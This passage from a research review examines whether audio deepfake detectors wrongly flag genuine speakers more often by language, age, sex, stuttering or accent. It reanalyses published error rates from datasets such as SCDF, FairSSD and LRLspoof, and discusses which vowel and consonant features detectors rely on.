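| DFADD | 45.3% | 98.0% | 0.9% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 49.4% | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| Codecfake | 35.9% | 48.1% | 25.4% |
| SpeechFake (English and Chinese) | 32.9% | 36.4% | 30.1% |
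| SpoofCeleb | 27.7% | 2.4% | 71.2% |
| FSW | 36.8% | 0.7% | 92.2% |
| CD-ADD | 35.1% | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 42.9% | 0.3% | 95.9% |

Changing only the training set took the detector from flagging nearly all genuine clips to flagging almost none, and the equal error rate doesn't show which of the two happened. These figures can't be used to rank the languages, because they pool 14 of them and about two-thirds of the genuine clips are in English or Chinese. But with one training set, the detector flagged 97.5% of genuine clips. Even if all 458 genuine clips it cleared were in the other twelve languages, it would still have flagged 92% of the genuine clips in those languages.

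The paper reports equal error rates by language for three detectors, and the most difficult languages differ by detector. French was among the easiest for AASIST (16.4%) and the hardest for ML_SSLFG (80.4%, far worse than chance). English was not the easiest for any of the three. Some of the rates are based on very few fakes, with only 13 in Hebrew and 3 in Hungarian. Li, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the small samples may make the results for some languages unreliable.

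### Fifty speakers from the European Parliament

In the comparisons so far, microphones, rooms and platforms differ along with language. *SCDF* (Staněk, Srna and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids this by taking all its genuine speech from recordings of the European Parliament. It covers English, German, French, Spanish and Czech, with five men and five women per language and 25 genuine clips per person, or 250 per language. It also includes 236,000 synthetic clips of the same 50 people, made with two text-to-speech programs and two voice converters, and lists each speaker's age and sex.

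The five detectors tested were all built on XLS-R. Two were trained on ASVspoof 2019 and three on ASVspoof 5. The table gives the equal error rates, each calculated from a single language's genuine and synthetic clips.

| Training set and classifier | Czech | German | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, AASIST | 5.3% | 10.0% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| ASVspoof 2019, MHFA | 10.4% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 11.0% | 15.2% |
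| ASVspoof 5, AASIST | 13.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% | 14.1% | 13.5% |
| ASVspoof 5, MHFA | 13.0% | 12.8% | 11.5% | 8.0% | 8.6% |
| ASVspoof 5, SLS | 12.4% | 18.4% | 15.0% | 12.8% | 12.6% |

German had the highest rate with three of the five detectors. Czech, which has the fewest speakers of the five languages, had the lowest rate with three. One would not expect this if languages with fewer speakers had higher error rates.

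Staněk and colleagues ran the Kruskal–Wallis test separately on genuine and synthetic clips to find out which kind caused the differences. The test ranks all the scores together and checks whether the average rank differs between languages by more than chance would explain. The difference was significant at the 1% level for synthetic clips with every detector, but it was not significant for genuine clips with any of them.

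This is the most direct evidence that a speaker's language can affect missed fakes without affecting wrongful flags, but the test on genuine speech had much less statistical power. Each language had 47,200 synthetic clips and only 250 genuine ones. Assuming independent clips and a constant shift in one language's scores relative to the other four, the test on synthetic clips has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.02 standard deviations. The test on genuine clips needs a shift of about 0.3 for the same chance. So even if language shifted both sets of scores by 0.1 standard deviations, the tests would probably find a significant effect for fakes and no significant effect for genuine speech.

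A shift of 0.3 standard deviations can still matter. It would raise the rate of wrongful flags from 2.3% to 4.5% in the invented example from the first section, where the threshold sits two standard deviations above the mean score for genuine speech. Counting flags directly would be no more sensitive. If a detector flagged 5 of 250 clips in one language and 15 of 250 in another, the rate would triple, but the difference would not be significant at the 1% level.

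Each language also has only ten speakers, and a detector may judge clips from the same speaker alike. If the scores of any two clips from one speaker had a correlation of 0.5, the 250 clips would carry as much information as 19 independent ones. But with that much correlation, the test that Staněk and colleagues ran would have found a difference between languages about nine times in ten even if none existed, because one group of ten speakers would differ from another by chance. It found no significant difference for any of the five detectors. The detectors share a pretrained model and were tested on the same clips, so these aren't five independent checks, but the result suggests that scores for genuine speech clustered only weakly by speaker in this data.

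SCDF can therefore rule out large effects for these languages and detectors. It would almost certainly have detected a shift as large as the one FairSSD implied between South Asian and Canadian women, which was 1.4 standard deviations at the balanced threshold. It might have missed a doubling of a low rate of wrongful flags. All five languages are official languages of the European Union, and the speakers are practised public speakers, so the result doesn't extend to languages with little recorded speech.

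### Equal error rates across many languages

Huang and colleagues trained two detectors of the same kind on English and Chinese and tested them on 46 languages. The fakes in the test came from generators that had also supplied the training data, so unfamiliar generators can't explain errors in the 44 other languages.

AASIST, a small network with no pretraining, had equal error rates of 0.6% on English and 20.3% on Hindi after 50 rounds of training. The detector that puts AASIST on top of XLS-R had rates of 0.15% on English and 0.98% on Hindi, and no other language listed separately in the paper was above 0.42%. Huang and colleagues think most of the improvement comes from XLS-R's pretraining on many languages. The amount of training also mattered, since the combined detector still had rates of about 12% on French and Hindi after only 20 rounds.

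Huang and colleagues pooled 37 less-studied languages and found an equal error rate of 0.23% for the XLS-R detector after 50 rounds. This rate uses one threshold for the whole pool, so the detector wrongly flagged 0.23% of all the genuine clips. If each language supplied about the same number of genuine clips, the average rate across languages would be 0.23%, and no single language's rate could exceed about 8.5% (37 × 0.23%), even if all the wrongly flagged clips came from it. However, the threshold was set on the test clips themselves, so a bank that set its threshold on English calls might see higher rates.

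HQ-MPSD reports much worse results for detectors that also learned from English. Li, Alber and colleagues trained five detectors on English audiobook clips and tested how well they separated genuine clips from partly synthetic ones in seven other languages. The equal error rate of TDAM, the best detector on English, rose from 0.29% on English to between 27.5% and 36.1% on the other languages. The detector built on XLS-R went from 0.59% to between 41% and 44%, so multilingual pretraining did not protect it here. None of the seven languages (French, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch and Polish) was in the training data, though most are well known. The order of difficulty varied by detector, with Polish the hardest of the seven for TDAM and the easiest for a detector that used hand-crafted features.

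The main resource for South-East Asia is *SEA-Spoof* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), which pairs more than 300 hours of genuine and synthetic speech in Tamil, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese. Existing detectors did much worse on these languages, but further training on some of the new data (fine-tuning) restored most of their performance. The detectors could therefore learn to handle the languages, but these results don't show whether they had wrongly flagged genuine speech or missed fakes.

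*Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses SEA-Spoof to test detectors on languages missing from their training. The experiments hold out every combination of one to five of the six languages and train on the rest. Equal error rates were higher when the held-out languages were further from the training languages, as measured by a language identification program. Few other researchers can check such results because, according to *Bridging the SEA Gap* (2026), the makers of SEA-Spoof had not released it. That paper introduces a public alternative called SEA-CF.

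*AT-ADD* (2026), a more recent competition, is the widest test of whether the amount of training data in a language matters. It covers 96 languages and analyses the 58 that had at least 20 genuine and 20 synthetic clips in the evaluation. It reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for genuine and synthetic clips, which combines wrongful flags with missed synthetic clips. The five best entries averaged 81.7% in languages with fewer than 100 training clips and 86.8% in those with at least 1,000. The winning entry's scores barely differed, at 90.2% and 91.8%. Across individual languages, scores were only weakly correlated with the amount of training data (a rank correlation of 0.21). Some of these languages have only 20 genuine clips, so a single wrongful flag changes their rate of wrongful flags by five percentage points.

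El Kheir and colleagues measured the fairness of the detectors in DeepFense with a score called GARBE, where 0 means perfect equality and higher scores mean more inequality. GARBE is usually a weighted sum of two Gini coefficients, which economists use to measure income inequality. Each coefficient measures how unevenly one type of error is spread across groups. For language, ten detectors scored between 0.15 and 0.28, and those trained on ASVspoof 2019 scored worse than the same designs trained on CodecFake, a collection of fakes from neural audio codecs.

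The equal error rates by language suggest the opposite. With ASVspoof 2019 training, the gap between the easiest and hardest of 23 languages was 2 to 12 points for the detectors whose ranges the paper gives. With CodecFake training, it was 25 to 31 points. The two measures probably disagree because a Gini coefficient is relative, so error rates of 1% and 2% give the same coefficient as rates of 20% and 40%. A detector that does badly in every language can therefore get a good fairness score, much as the FairSSD detector that flagged everybody had no gap between groups.

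German was the hardest language for the detectors trained on CodecFake, at 29% to 36%, while Maltese and Estonian were easy. The speech in these 23 languages comes from MLAAD, a set of synthetic clips, and El Kheir and colleagues don't say which genuine recordings they compared with each language. If they used the same genuine clips every time, the differences between languages can only come from the fakes.

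### Tests with no genuine speech

The study with the most detailed results for small languages, *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026), contains no genuine speech. Its dataset, LRLspoof, has 2,732 hours of synthetic speech in 66 languages, generated with 24 text-to-speech programs. The researchers count 45 of the languages as low-resource, meaning that Common Voice had less than 100 hours of read speech in them. They left out genuine speech on purpose, because if they had borrowed it from other collections, a detector could have told it from the synthetic speech by the recording conditions. A fair test would need genuine recordings that match the fakes in speakers, text and channel.

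Borodin and colleagues set a threshold for each of 11 public detectors at the equal error rate on six existing test sets pooled together, then measured what share of LRLspoof clips each detector caught. Averaged over all languages, the detectors caught between 26.8% and 90.4%. Catch rates varied even more between languages within a single detector, with Nes2Net catching 0.01% of the Catalan fakes and 99.8% of the Chechen ones. Some of this variation reflects the programs that made the fakes, so they also compared pairs of languages with the same program. With Parler-TTS, one detector's catch rates for English and Polish differed by 94 percentage points.

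A detector with a high catch rate may also flag many genuine speakers. AASIST3 had the best average catch rate, 90.4%, but at a threshold where it flagged 41% of the genuine clips in the six calibration sets. For the other detectors, that share ranged from 6% to 45%. A detector that catches 99.8% of Chechen fakes may have found real flaws in them or may label anything in Chechen synthetic, and only tests on genuine Chechen recordings could show which.

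The averages hint that detectors may flag genuine speakers of less-studied languages more often. Borodin and colleagues write that several detectors did noticeably worse in low-resource languages, but in their summary, ten of the 11 detectors caught a larger share of fakes in those languages than across all 66 languages, by 2 to 6 percentage points. Detectors may be more likely to label speech as synthetic when the language is unfamiliar, in which case they would also flag more genuine speakers. Another possible explanation is that text-to-speech programs are worse in these languages, which would make the fakes easier to catch.

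### Languages without a count

The widest direct count of genuine clips wrongly flagged is for ARCAS 290M, and it covers 23 languages, most of them European. Hindi is the only South Asian language, and one of its 292 genuine clips was flagged. Indonesian is the only South-East Asian language. Icelandic had 15 genuine clips, too few to draw a conclusion from. The VeriSpoof tests add Arabic.

For other Indian languages, the published tests don't directly report how often detectors wrongly flag genuine speakers. ARCAS 290M caught all but 17 of 741,594 fakes in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu from IndicSynth, a collection with no genuine speech. Selvarajan and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure false alarms. The IndicSynth paper added genuine recordings from another collection and found equal error rates between 8% and 93% for detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019. *Indic-CodecFake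 meets SATYAM* (2026) likewise reports an equal error rate for each Indian language.

There appears to be no published count of genuine speakers wrongly flagged for any language of sub-Saharan Africa. Swahili is the only African language in LRLspoof, where individual detectors caught from 0.2% to 99.6% of the Swahili fakes. In DeepFense, which includes Swahili among its 23 MLAAD languages, detectors built on wav2vec 2.0 and trained on ASVspoof 2019 had equal error rates of about 15% on Swahili, while those built on two other pretrained models had about 2%. Neither result involves a known set of genuine Swahili speakers.

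Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested detectors on audio that circulated online in 2024. In Selvarajan and colleagues' summary, the best of eight commercial audio detectors gave the right verdict on 89% of clips. That figure combines genuine speech flagged as fake with fake speech passed as genuine, so it doesn't show how often genuine speakers were flagged.

Newer test sets could supply some of the missing counts. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (2026) describes an evaluation set with 50,000 genuine clips in English, Singapore English, Mandarin, Taiwanese Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese. The proportion of fakes varies among these groups, with more fake than genuine clips in Singapore English and fewer in Taiwanese Mandarin. A fair comparison would therefore need a count of flagged genuine clips rather than accuracy.

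## Do age, sex and speech impairment change the risk of a wrongful flag?

Age, sex and stuttering each changed the rate of wrongful flags in at least one published test, but whether the rate rose or fell often depended on the detector. The clearest differences come from Wav2Vec2-AASIST, the only detector in FairSSD that performed adequately on volunteers' recordings. It wrongly flagged female teenagers and people who stutter at well above its usual rate for American speakers. For people over 70, researchers have measured only error rates that combine wrongful flags with missed fakes. There seem to be no counts of wrongful flags for children or for people whose speech is affected by Parkinson's disease or dysarthria (poor control of the speech muscles).

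### Teenagers and people in their 60s

Yadav and colleagues compared six age groups of American English speakers, from teenagers to people in their 60s, with 8,900 genuine clips per group and separate tests for women and men. They conclude that most detectors wrongly flag teenagers and people in their 60s more often than other age groups, though their tables support this better for teenagers.

One of the six detectors flagged everybody, which leaves five detectors and two sexes, or ten comparisons. At the balanced threshold, teenagers had the highest rate in six of the ten. People in their 60s had the highest rate in two and the lowest in three. Four of the five detectors flagged more than 40% of every age group, so the age differences matter most for Wav2Vec2-AASIST. These are its rates of wrongful flags:

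| Age | Women, balanced | Women, high | Men, balanced | Men, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teens | 35.9% | 12.8% | 33.6% | 4.1% |
| 20s | 29.5% | 2.3% | 27.0% | 2.6% |
| 30s | 23.8% | 1.4% | 21.7% | 2.4% |
| 40s | 30.4% | 1.9% | 26.0% | 4.0% |
| 50s | 23.2% | 2.7% | 27.0% | 3.2% |
| 60s | 17.4% | 0.6% | 28.6% | 1.5% |

At the high threshold, the detector flagged female teenagers nearly five times as often as any other group of women. Their equal error rate was also higher, at 11.5% against 1.9% to 4.0% for older women. The fakes were the same for every group, so the female teenagers' genuine clips must have scored closer to the fakes. The detector flagged male teenagers at almost the same rate as men in their 40s at the high threshold, which suggests that the cause isn't something about young voices in general. As with the Australian women in the accent test, a few unusual voices or microphones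 could explain the pattern.

The results for people in their 60s varied by detector, sex and threshold. Among women, Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged those in their 60s least often at both thresholds, while PS3DT flagged them most often (64.5%). Among men, Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged those in their 60s second most often at the balanced threshold and least often at the high one, while PS3DT flagged those in their 30s most often (81.7%).

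### Speakers over 70, and children

FairSSD left out people in their 70s, 80s and 90s because Common Voice had too few clips from them. SCDF, the dataset of European Parliament speakers, does include people of 70 and over. Staněk and colleagues report an equal error rate for each of five age bands:

| Training set and classifier | 20–39 | 40–49 | 50–59 | 60–69 | 70 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
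| ASVspoof 2019, AASIST | 6.0% | 6.9% | 7.4% | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| ASVspoof 2019, MHFA | 12.6% | 12.1% | 12.9% | 14.8% | 15.8% |
| ASVspoof 5, AASIST | 16.3% | 13.1% | 14.6% | 17.4% | 16.2% |
| ASVspoof 5, MHFA | 9.2% | 11.3% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| ASVspoof 5, SLS | 12.3% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 20.3% |

Four of the five detectors did worst on the oldest speakers, and the fifth did about as well on them as on the youngest. Staněk and colleagues attribute the trend to detectors being less likely to identify synthetic speech in an older person's voice. They reported separate tests on genuine and synthetic clips for language but not for age, so it's unclear whether wrongful flags rose too. The sample was also small, with fifty speakers across five age bands, an average of ten per band.

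*Bridging the Age Gap* (Phukan, Girish and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect. The study made its fakes by running genuine clips through neural audio codecs, networks that compress speech into a short code and rebuild it, so each fake had the same speaker, words and room as the original. It tested two detectors trained on an earlier collection of codec fakes in English and Chinese. Their equal error rates were 14.1% and 12.9% on English speakers aged 18 to 45, and 27.5% and 25.8% on those over 60. The rates were 30.2% and 28.3% on Mandarin conversations between people aged 75 to 85, but there was no younger Mandarin group for comparison.

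The English result rests on very few people. The paper reports only twelve older speakers in the corpus, two of whom make up the test group. It also reports 720 genuine clips from older speakers, which doesn't fit a corpus averaging 12 clips per speaker. The doubling may therefore reflect two voices. It also doesn't show which error grew. Phukan and colleagues describe older people as vulnerable to undetected fakes, but the equal error rate would also rise if the detectors flagged more of their genuine speech. When the researchers trained detectors on older speakers, a wav2vec 2.0 detector's rate fell to about 11%, and their best system reached 1.7%. Part of that gain may come from the codecs, since fakes from one codec family appeared in both training and testing.

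No published study seems to have counted wrongful flags on children's speech. The youngest speakers in these tests are the Common Voice teenagers.

### Men and women in FairSSD and SCDF

Yadav and colleagues conclude that most detectors flag men more often than women. They compared American speakers in their 20s, 30s and 60s, and at the balanced threshold the detectors flagged men more often in 11 of 15 comparisons. PS3DT had the widest gap, flagging 81.4% of clips from men in their 30s and 41.5% of clips from women in the same age group.

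The results for Wav2Vec2-AASIST don't fit this conclusion. At the balanced threshold, it flagged women slightly more often than men among speakers in their 20s (29.1% against 27.0%) and 30s (23.8% against 21.4%), but men much more often among those in their 60s (28.7% against 17.3%). At the high threshold, it flagged men more often in all three age groups, though never more than 2.7% of them. Among British, Australian and South Asian speakers in their 20s, it flagged women more often at both thresholds.

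In SCDF, four of the five detectors had lower equal error rates for women, by 0.6 to 3.7 percentage points. Scores differed between the sexes by a statistically significant amount for three detectors.

### Sex in the 2026 studies of ASVspoof 5

Three 2026 papers by overlapping teams look for sex differences on ASVspoof 5, which has nearly equal numbers of clips from women and men. In *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (March 2026), Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila tested the AASIST network and four versions of an image-style network, ResNet-18, each with a different input. They set each detector's threshold at the point where its two error rates were equal on separate development clips. They report higher rates of wrongful flags for men with AASIST (35.8% against 27.9%) and for women with three of the ResNet versions.

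The figures for the ResNet versions appear to describe the other error. The version that uses the constant-Q transform (CQT), a frequency analysis suited to pitch, is an example. For women, the paper gives a "true positive rate" of 47.4%, a "false positive rate" of 35.7%, and an overall share of 38.0% of clips labelled positive. The team's next paper puts the ratio of genuine to synthetic clips from women at 1 to 4.10, so 19.6% are genuine. If "positive" means synthetic, as the paper defines it, the share of clips labelled positive should be about 45%. If it means genuine, the sum works:

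$$0.196\times 47.4\%+0.804\times 35.7\%\approx 38.0\%$$

The same holds for men and for the other three ResNet versions, and the paper's precision figures also fit only this reading. The swap may have happened because the study's detection score is the probability that a clip is genuine. On this reading, the printed "false positive rate" is the share of fakes that the detector accepted, and the rate of wrongful flags is 100% minus the "true positive rate".

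| ResNet input | Printed rate, women | Printed rate, men | Implied wrongful flags, women | Implied wrongful flags, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQT | 35.7% | 27.1% | 52.6% | 64.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 27.3% | 23.1% | 34.0% | 36.9% |
| WavLM | 11.0% | 9.6% | 45.7% | 48.9% |
| Log-spectrogram | 28.2% | 28.9% | 50.2% | 49.9% |

On this reading, three of the four versions flagged men more often than women, by 3 to 11 points, and the log-spectrogram version flagged both about equally often. Neither reading reproduces the AASIST figures for both sexes.

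In their May paper, *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection*, Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026) again report a gap of 7.8 points for AASIST, but this time with women flagged more often. They don't mention the change of direction, which makes the AASIST result harder to interpret. Their other detector, which combines wav2vec 2.0 with ResNet-18, has a reported gap of 5.4 points against women, but there are signs that this direction is also reversed. The reported ratio of false positives to false negatives differs by 1.27 between the sexes. With about four fakes to each genuine clip and error rates near 28%, that ratio should be around 0.25 if "positive" means synthetic and around 4 if it means genuine. A difference of 1.27 is plausible only if the ratio is around 4.

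Equal error rates, which don't depend on which class is called positive, were higher for women than for men with both detectors: 24.9% against 21.4% for AASIST, and 28.4% against 27.0% for the other. Fursule and colleagues rule out an imbalance in the training data, which had almost equal numbers of clips from women and men. They suggest that the causes include acoustic differences and the mix of fakes in the evaluation set, which has more fakes per genuine clip for women. That ratio can't by itself change the rate of wrongful flags, which is a share of genuine clips, or the rate of missed fakes, which is a share of fakes. But the evaluation set also has 13.4% more fakes of women's voices from unfamiliar generators, and a difference in the types of fake could affect missed fakes, though not wrongful flags at a fixed threshold.

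In July, Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026), in *What You Train Is What You Get*, varied the share of each sex in the training data directly. They trained 384 small detectors, each on fakes from a single generator, with training sets that ranged from all women to all men. Here the printed precision figures are consistent with "positive" meaning synthetic, so the false positive rates do describe wrongful flags. These are the average gaps in wrongful flags for the detectors built on WavLM, a self-supervised speech model, when the test fakes came from the generator used in training:

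| Training speech | Sex with more errors | Gap in wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|
| Women only | Men | 2.4 points |
| All the women's clips and half of the men's | Men | 1.2 points |
| Both sexes equally | Women | 0.5 points |
| All the men's clips and half of the women's | Women | 1.7 points |
| Men only | Women | 5.0 points |

Fursule and colleagues conclude that detectors do worse on the sex with less training speech, a pattern they found for 31 of the 32 generators. They did not ensure that the training and test clips came from different speakers, so the detectors may have learned from some of the test voices. The pattern weakened on fakes from unfamiliar generators. Detectors then did worse on women in seven of the nine training mixes, including two with more women's speech than men's, and the average equal error rates were 30% or more. With balanced training, the gap between the sexes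 in wrongful flags was 2.7 points in these tests, about five times as large as in tests with familiar fakes.

DeepFense partly supports the same explanation. El Kheir and colleagues found that all five detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 had higher equal error rates for women, by 0.5 to 12.6 points. All five trained on CodecFake, where 81% of the clips are women's, had higher rates for men, by 0.3 to 4.7 points. They attribute the reversal to the sex balance of the training data, but their analysis doesn't give the share of women's clips in ASVspoof 2019. They also write that the CodecFake detectors reject too much genuine male speech, which equal error rates alone can't show. The CodecFake detectors had smaller gaps in equal error rate than those trained on ASVspoof 2019, but were less even between the sexes on the fairness score GARBE. A shift in one sex's scores relative to a shared threshold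 would explain this, but the paper doesn't report the rates of wrongful flags and missed fakes separately.

### Stuttering

Yadav and colleagues tested the six FairSSD detectors on 21,855 genuine clips from SEP-28k, a collection of podcasts with people who stutter. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 81.9% of the clips at the balanced threshold and at least 71% at every threshold. The mean equal error rate was 36.3%, compared with 5.3% on ASVspoof 2019. They conclude that all the detectors flag stuttered speech more than fluent speech.

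The ASVspoof clips are clean laboratory recordings, and most of these detectors also failed on fluent volunteers. The table compares the podcasts with the twelve groups of American Common Voice speakers from the age study, at the balanced threshold.

| Detector | Podcasts with people who stutter | Fluent American speakers, lowest to highest group |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-AASIST | 70.0% | 17.4%–35.9% |
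| PS3DT | 52.0% | 41.6%–81.7% |
| MFCC-ResNet | 87.4% | 71.8%–89.8% |
| TSSDNet | 88.1% | 91.9%–98.6% |
| Spec-ResNet | 96.4% | 99.0%–99.9% |
| LFCC-GMMs | 97.3% | 100% |

Five of the six detectors flagged the podcast clips no more often than at least one fluent group, and three flagged them less often than every fluent group. The average does not show this. American men in their 30s, with no stutter mentioned, also had a mean rate of 81.9%.

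Wav2Vec2-AASIST is the exception, flagging the podcast clips about twice as often as the most-flagged American group. At the high threshold, it flagged 25.0% of the podcast clips, against at most 12.8% for the American groups. Both rates are close to those for South Asian women in the accent test.

Even this result doesn't isolate stuttering. Podcasts are conversations, often with compressed sound, while Common Voice volunteers read sentences aloud. Yadav and colleagues removed clips with poor sound, music or no speech, but they don't describe removing clips in which the speaker is fluent. SEP-28k was made to help programs find individual stutters, so researchers could compare wrongful flags on fluent and stuttered clips from the same podcasts, which would share microphones and many of the same voices.

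### Dysarthria and Parkinson's disease

No published test appears to give a detector's rate of wrongful flags for people with dysarthria or Parkinson's disease. Such a test is worth running because Parkinson's disease can alter loudness, pitch, articulation, speaking rate and rhythm. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) lists studies in which programs identified speakers with the disease in one clinical collection with 81% to 89% accuracy. A network can therefore pick up differences between these speakers and others, although the paper warns that few researchers have checked whether such programs rely on incidental differences between the recordings instead.

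In *Voice Cloning for Dysarthric Speech Synthesis* (2025), a speech-language pathologist judged 30% of the synthetic dysarthric clips to be real, and the pathologist's answers for the same clip varied between attempts. This suggests that cloned dysarthric speech can be convincing, but it does not measure how often a detector would mistake a patient's own voice for a clone.

### Combinations of traits

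None of these tests treats older speakers with a regional accent, or South Asian speakers who stutter, as a separate group. FairSSD tested women and men separately throughout, but it compared ages only among American speakers and accents only among people in their 20s. Its results therefore don't cover the combined effect of age and accent.

Those pairs show that separate effects can't simply be added. With Wav2Vec2-AASIST at the high threshold, being South Asian raised the rate of wrongful flags among men from 2.7% to 6.8%. If the accent had shifted women's scores by the same amount, and each group's scores followed a normal curve, about 6% of the South Asian women's clips would have been flagged, but 27.5% were. Separate averages for South Asians and for women would have hidden most of this difference. A few unusual speakers could account for some of it.

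The existing datasets are too small for much further analysis. SCDF has fifty speakers across five languages, two sexes and five age bands, an average of one speaker per combination. Staněk and colleagues also recorded the speakers' ethnicity and education, but didn't analyse them because some groups were too small. The English recordings in Phukan and colleagues' study come from White, Black and South Asian adults of different ages, but they report results only by age.

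## Which features of accents and languages could a detector mistake for synthesis?

No published experiment seems to have traced a wrongful flag to a particular feature of someone's accent. Researchers have shown that speech synthesizers reproduce some sounds less faithfully than others, and that a program can use the differences to tell synthetic speech from genuine speech. A genuine speaker whose vowels, consonants or rhythm are rare in the training data could plausibly show similar differences and so get a similar score. There is also some evidence that synthesizers tend to flatten regional accents, which would instead make a strong accent a sign of a human speaker.

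### Vowels

A vowel starts as a buzz from the vocal folds. The throat and mouth strengthen certain bands of frequencies, called formants, which are numbered from the lowest up. The first formant (F1) falls as the tongue rises, the second (F2) rises as the tongue moves forward, and the third (F3) usually falls when the lips round. For example, lowering the tongue turns "heed" into "had" and raises F1.

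Vowel formants vary by accent. Many Californians say "dude" with the tongue further forward than other Americans do, which raises the second formant, and many Midwesterners use the same vowel in "cot" and "caught". Second-language speakers often substitute the nearest vowel from their first language, so a Spanish speaker's "ship" and "sheep" may sound alike.

*Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen, 2026) reviews two ways in which synthesizers get vowels wrong. Some cloned vowels drift toward the middle of the vowel range, and some have formants of implausible width. The lower formants of natural speech are typically 40 to 200 Hz wide, because soft tissue, friction and the opening at the lips all absorb energy. A genuine speaker who uses one vowel where speakers in the detector's training data use two could resemble a clone with drifting vowels.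 Implausible widths are probably harder to confuse with an accent, since accents mostly change where the formants lie.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features*, tested how well vowels distinguish genuine from cloned speech when genuine recordings of the same person are available. They cloned the voices of six speakers of American English with two commercial tools. For each person, they fitted one statistical model to the genuine vowels and another to the clone's, then compared how well the two models fitted each new vowel. The vowel in "book" worked best, with equal error rates of 4.4% to 7.5% for four people interviewed on YouTube and 11.1% and 15.1% for two from open collections of clean recordings. The pitch of the whole recording did much worse, at 31% to 42%.

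The same vowel also distinguished two sets of genuine recordings of one person, made in different sessions, with equal error rates of 17% to 28%. A person's vowels therefore vary enough between recordings for a program to detect, so a mismatch with a reference recording doesn't prove cloning.

A general detector has no reference recording of the caller, so it relies on what it learned from its training speakers. A second formant (F2) that would be unusual for most of them may be normal for a Californian. Yang and colleagues speculate that voice clones don't capture dialect differences, but they did not compare accents or count false positives.

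### Consonants

A speaker makes *p*, *t* or *k* by blocking air in the mouth and then releasing it in a burst. The delay between the burst and the start of vocal fold vibration is called voice onset time. In the English word "pin" it is usually more than 50 milliseconds, and listeners hear a puff of air. The delay is much shorter in Spanish and French, and in the plain *p* of Hindi, and many speakers of these languages carry it over into English.

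Fricatives such as *f*, *s* and *sh* are made by forcing air through a narrow gap. The position of the gap determines which frequencies are loudest, and that position varies between accents. For example, the *s* of central and northern Spain is closer to an English *sh*. In the nasals *m* and *n*, air leaves through the nose while the closed mouth cancels certain frequencies.

According to Chhibber and colleagues' review, synthesizers can smooth the burst of a stop consonant until it sounds muffled and make fricatives sound slightly metallic. They also cite a test in which 23 modern generators reproduced pitch contours well but still modelled nasals and consonants such as *t* poorly. If a detector has learned to treat a weak burst as a sign of synthesis, it might also flag a Spanish speaker's genuine *p*, which has little of the breathy noise that follows an English one. Nobody seems to have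 tested this.

Some detectors rely heavily on consonants. Chhibber and colleagues built one that assigns a weight to each type of speech sound in a recording. Across three datasets, it gave the most weight to stops (sounds like *p* and *t*), fricatives, affricates such as *ch*, nasals, and the brief silences around them, and less to vowels. They also trained a separate detector on each group of sounds from ASVspoof 2019 and found the same order of importance. An unusual *t* would therefore probably affect a detector like this more than an unusual *a*.

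The best evidence that such cues depend on the speakers a program learned from is in *An evaluation study of consonants in synthetic speech* (Bhyravajjula, Pandey and Tang, 2026). They compared human speech with speech from 11 synthesizers, using 30 speakers from the VCTK collection and the single reader in LJSpeech. For each pair of speaker and synthesizer, they trained a small classifier on measurements such as duration and the slope of the frequency spectrum. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random synthetic sound scores as more synthetic than a random human one, where 0.5 is chance.

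| Sound | AUC, same speaker and synthesizer |
|---|---|
| Fricatives (*s*, *f*) | 0.95 |
| Affricates (*ch*, *j*) | 0.85 |
| Stops (*p*, *t*) | 0.83 |
| Approximants (*l*, *r*, *w*) | 0.76 |
| Nasals (*m*, *n*) | 0.71 |

A fricative classifier trained on one person still scored 0.86 on other people, while classifiers for the other sound classes fell to between 0.55 and 0.77. When Bhyravajjula and colleagues moved classifiers from one collection to the other, those for fricatives, stops and affricates scored below chance. This means that genuine sounds in the new collection tended to look more synthetic than the fakes, the pattern that produces wrongful flags. The two collections differ in speakers and microphones as well as accent, so the result doesn't show that accent was responsible.

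### Which differences belong to the machine?

Nallaguntla, Fursule and colleagues (2026), in *PhonemeDF*, compared all 39 English speech sounds across seven synthesizers. They took genuine recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, generated synthetic versions of the same sentences and cut both into individual sounds. For each sound they fitted a normal distribution $R$ to the genuine examples and another, $S$, to the synthetic ones, and measured the distance between them as

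$$D=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R\,\|\,S)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S\,\|\,R)\right]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With features from the self-supervised model WavLM, the sound in the middle of "measure" had a distance of at least 39 for every synthesizer, and the vowel in "boy" at least 15. The *t* sound never exceeded 6.2. Nallaguntla and colleagues conclude that diphthongs (vowels that glide, as in "boy"), fricatives and stops are the most useful sounds for detection.

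Synthesis may not have caused all of these differences. The "s" in "measure" and the "oy" in "boy" are among the rarest sounds in English, and estimates of this distance tend to be too high when there are few examples. With hand-crafted features, sounds with larger distances were usually easier to classify, but with WavLM features, consonants with larger distances tended to be harder to classify for all seven synthesizers. The overestimated distances might also explain this result.

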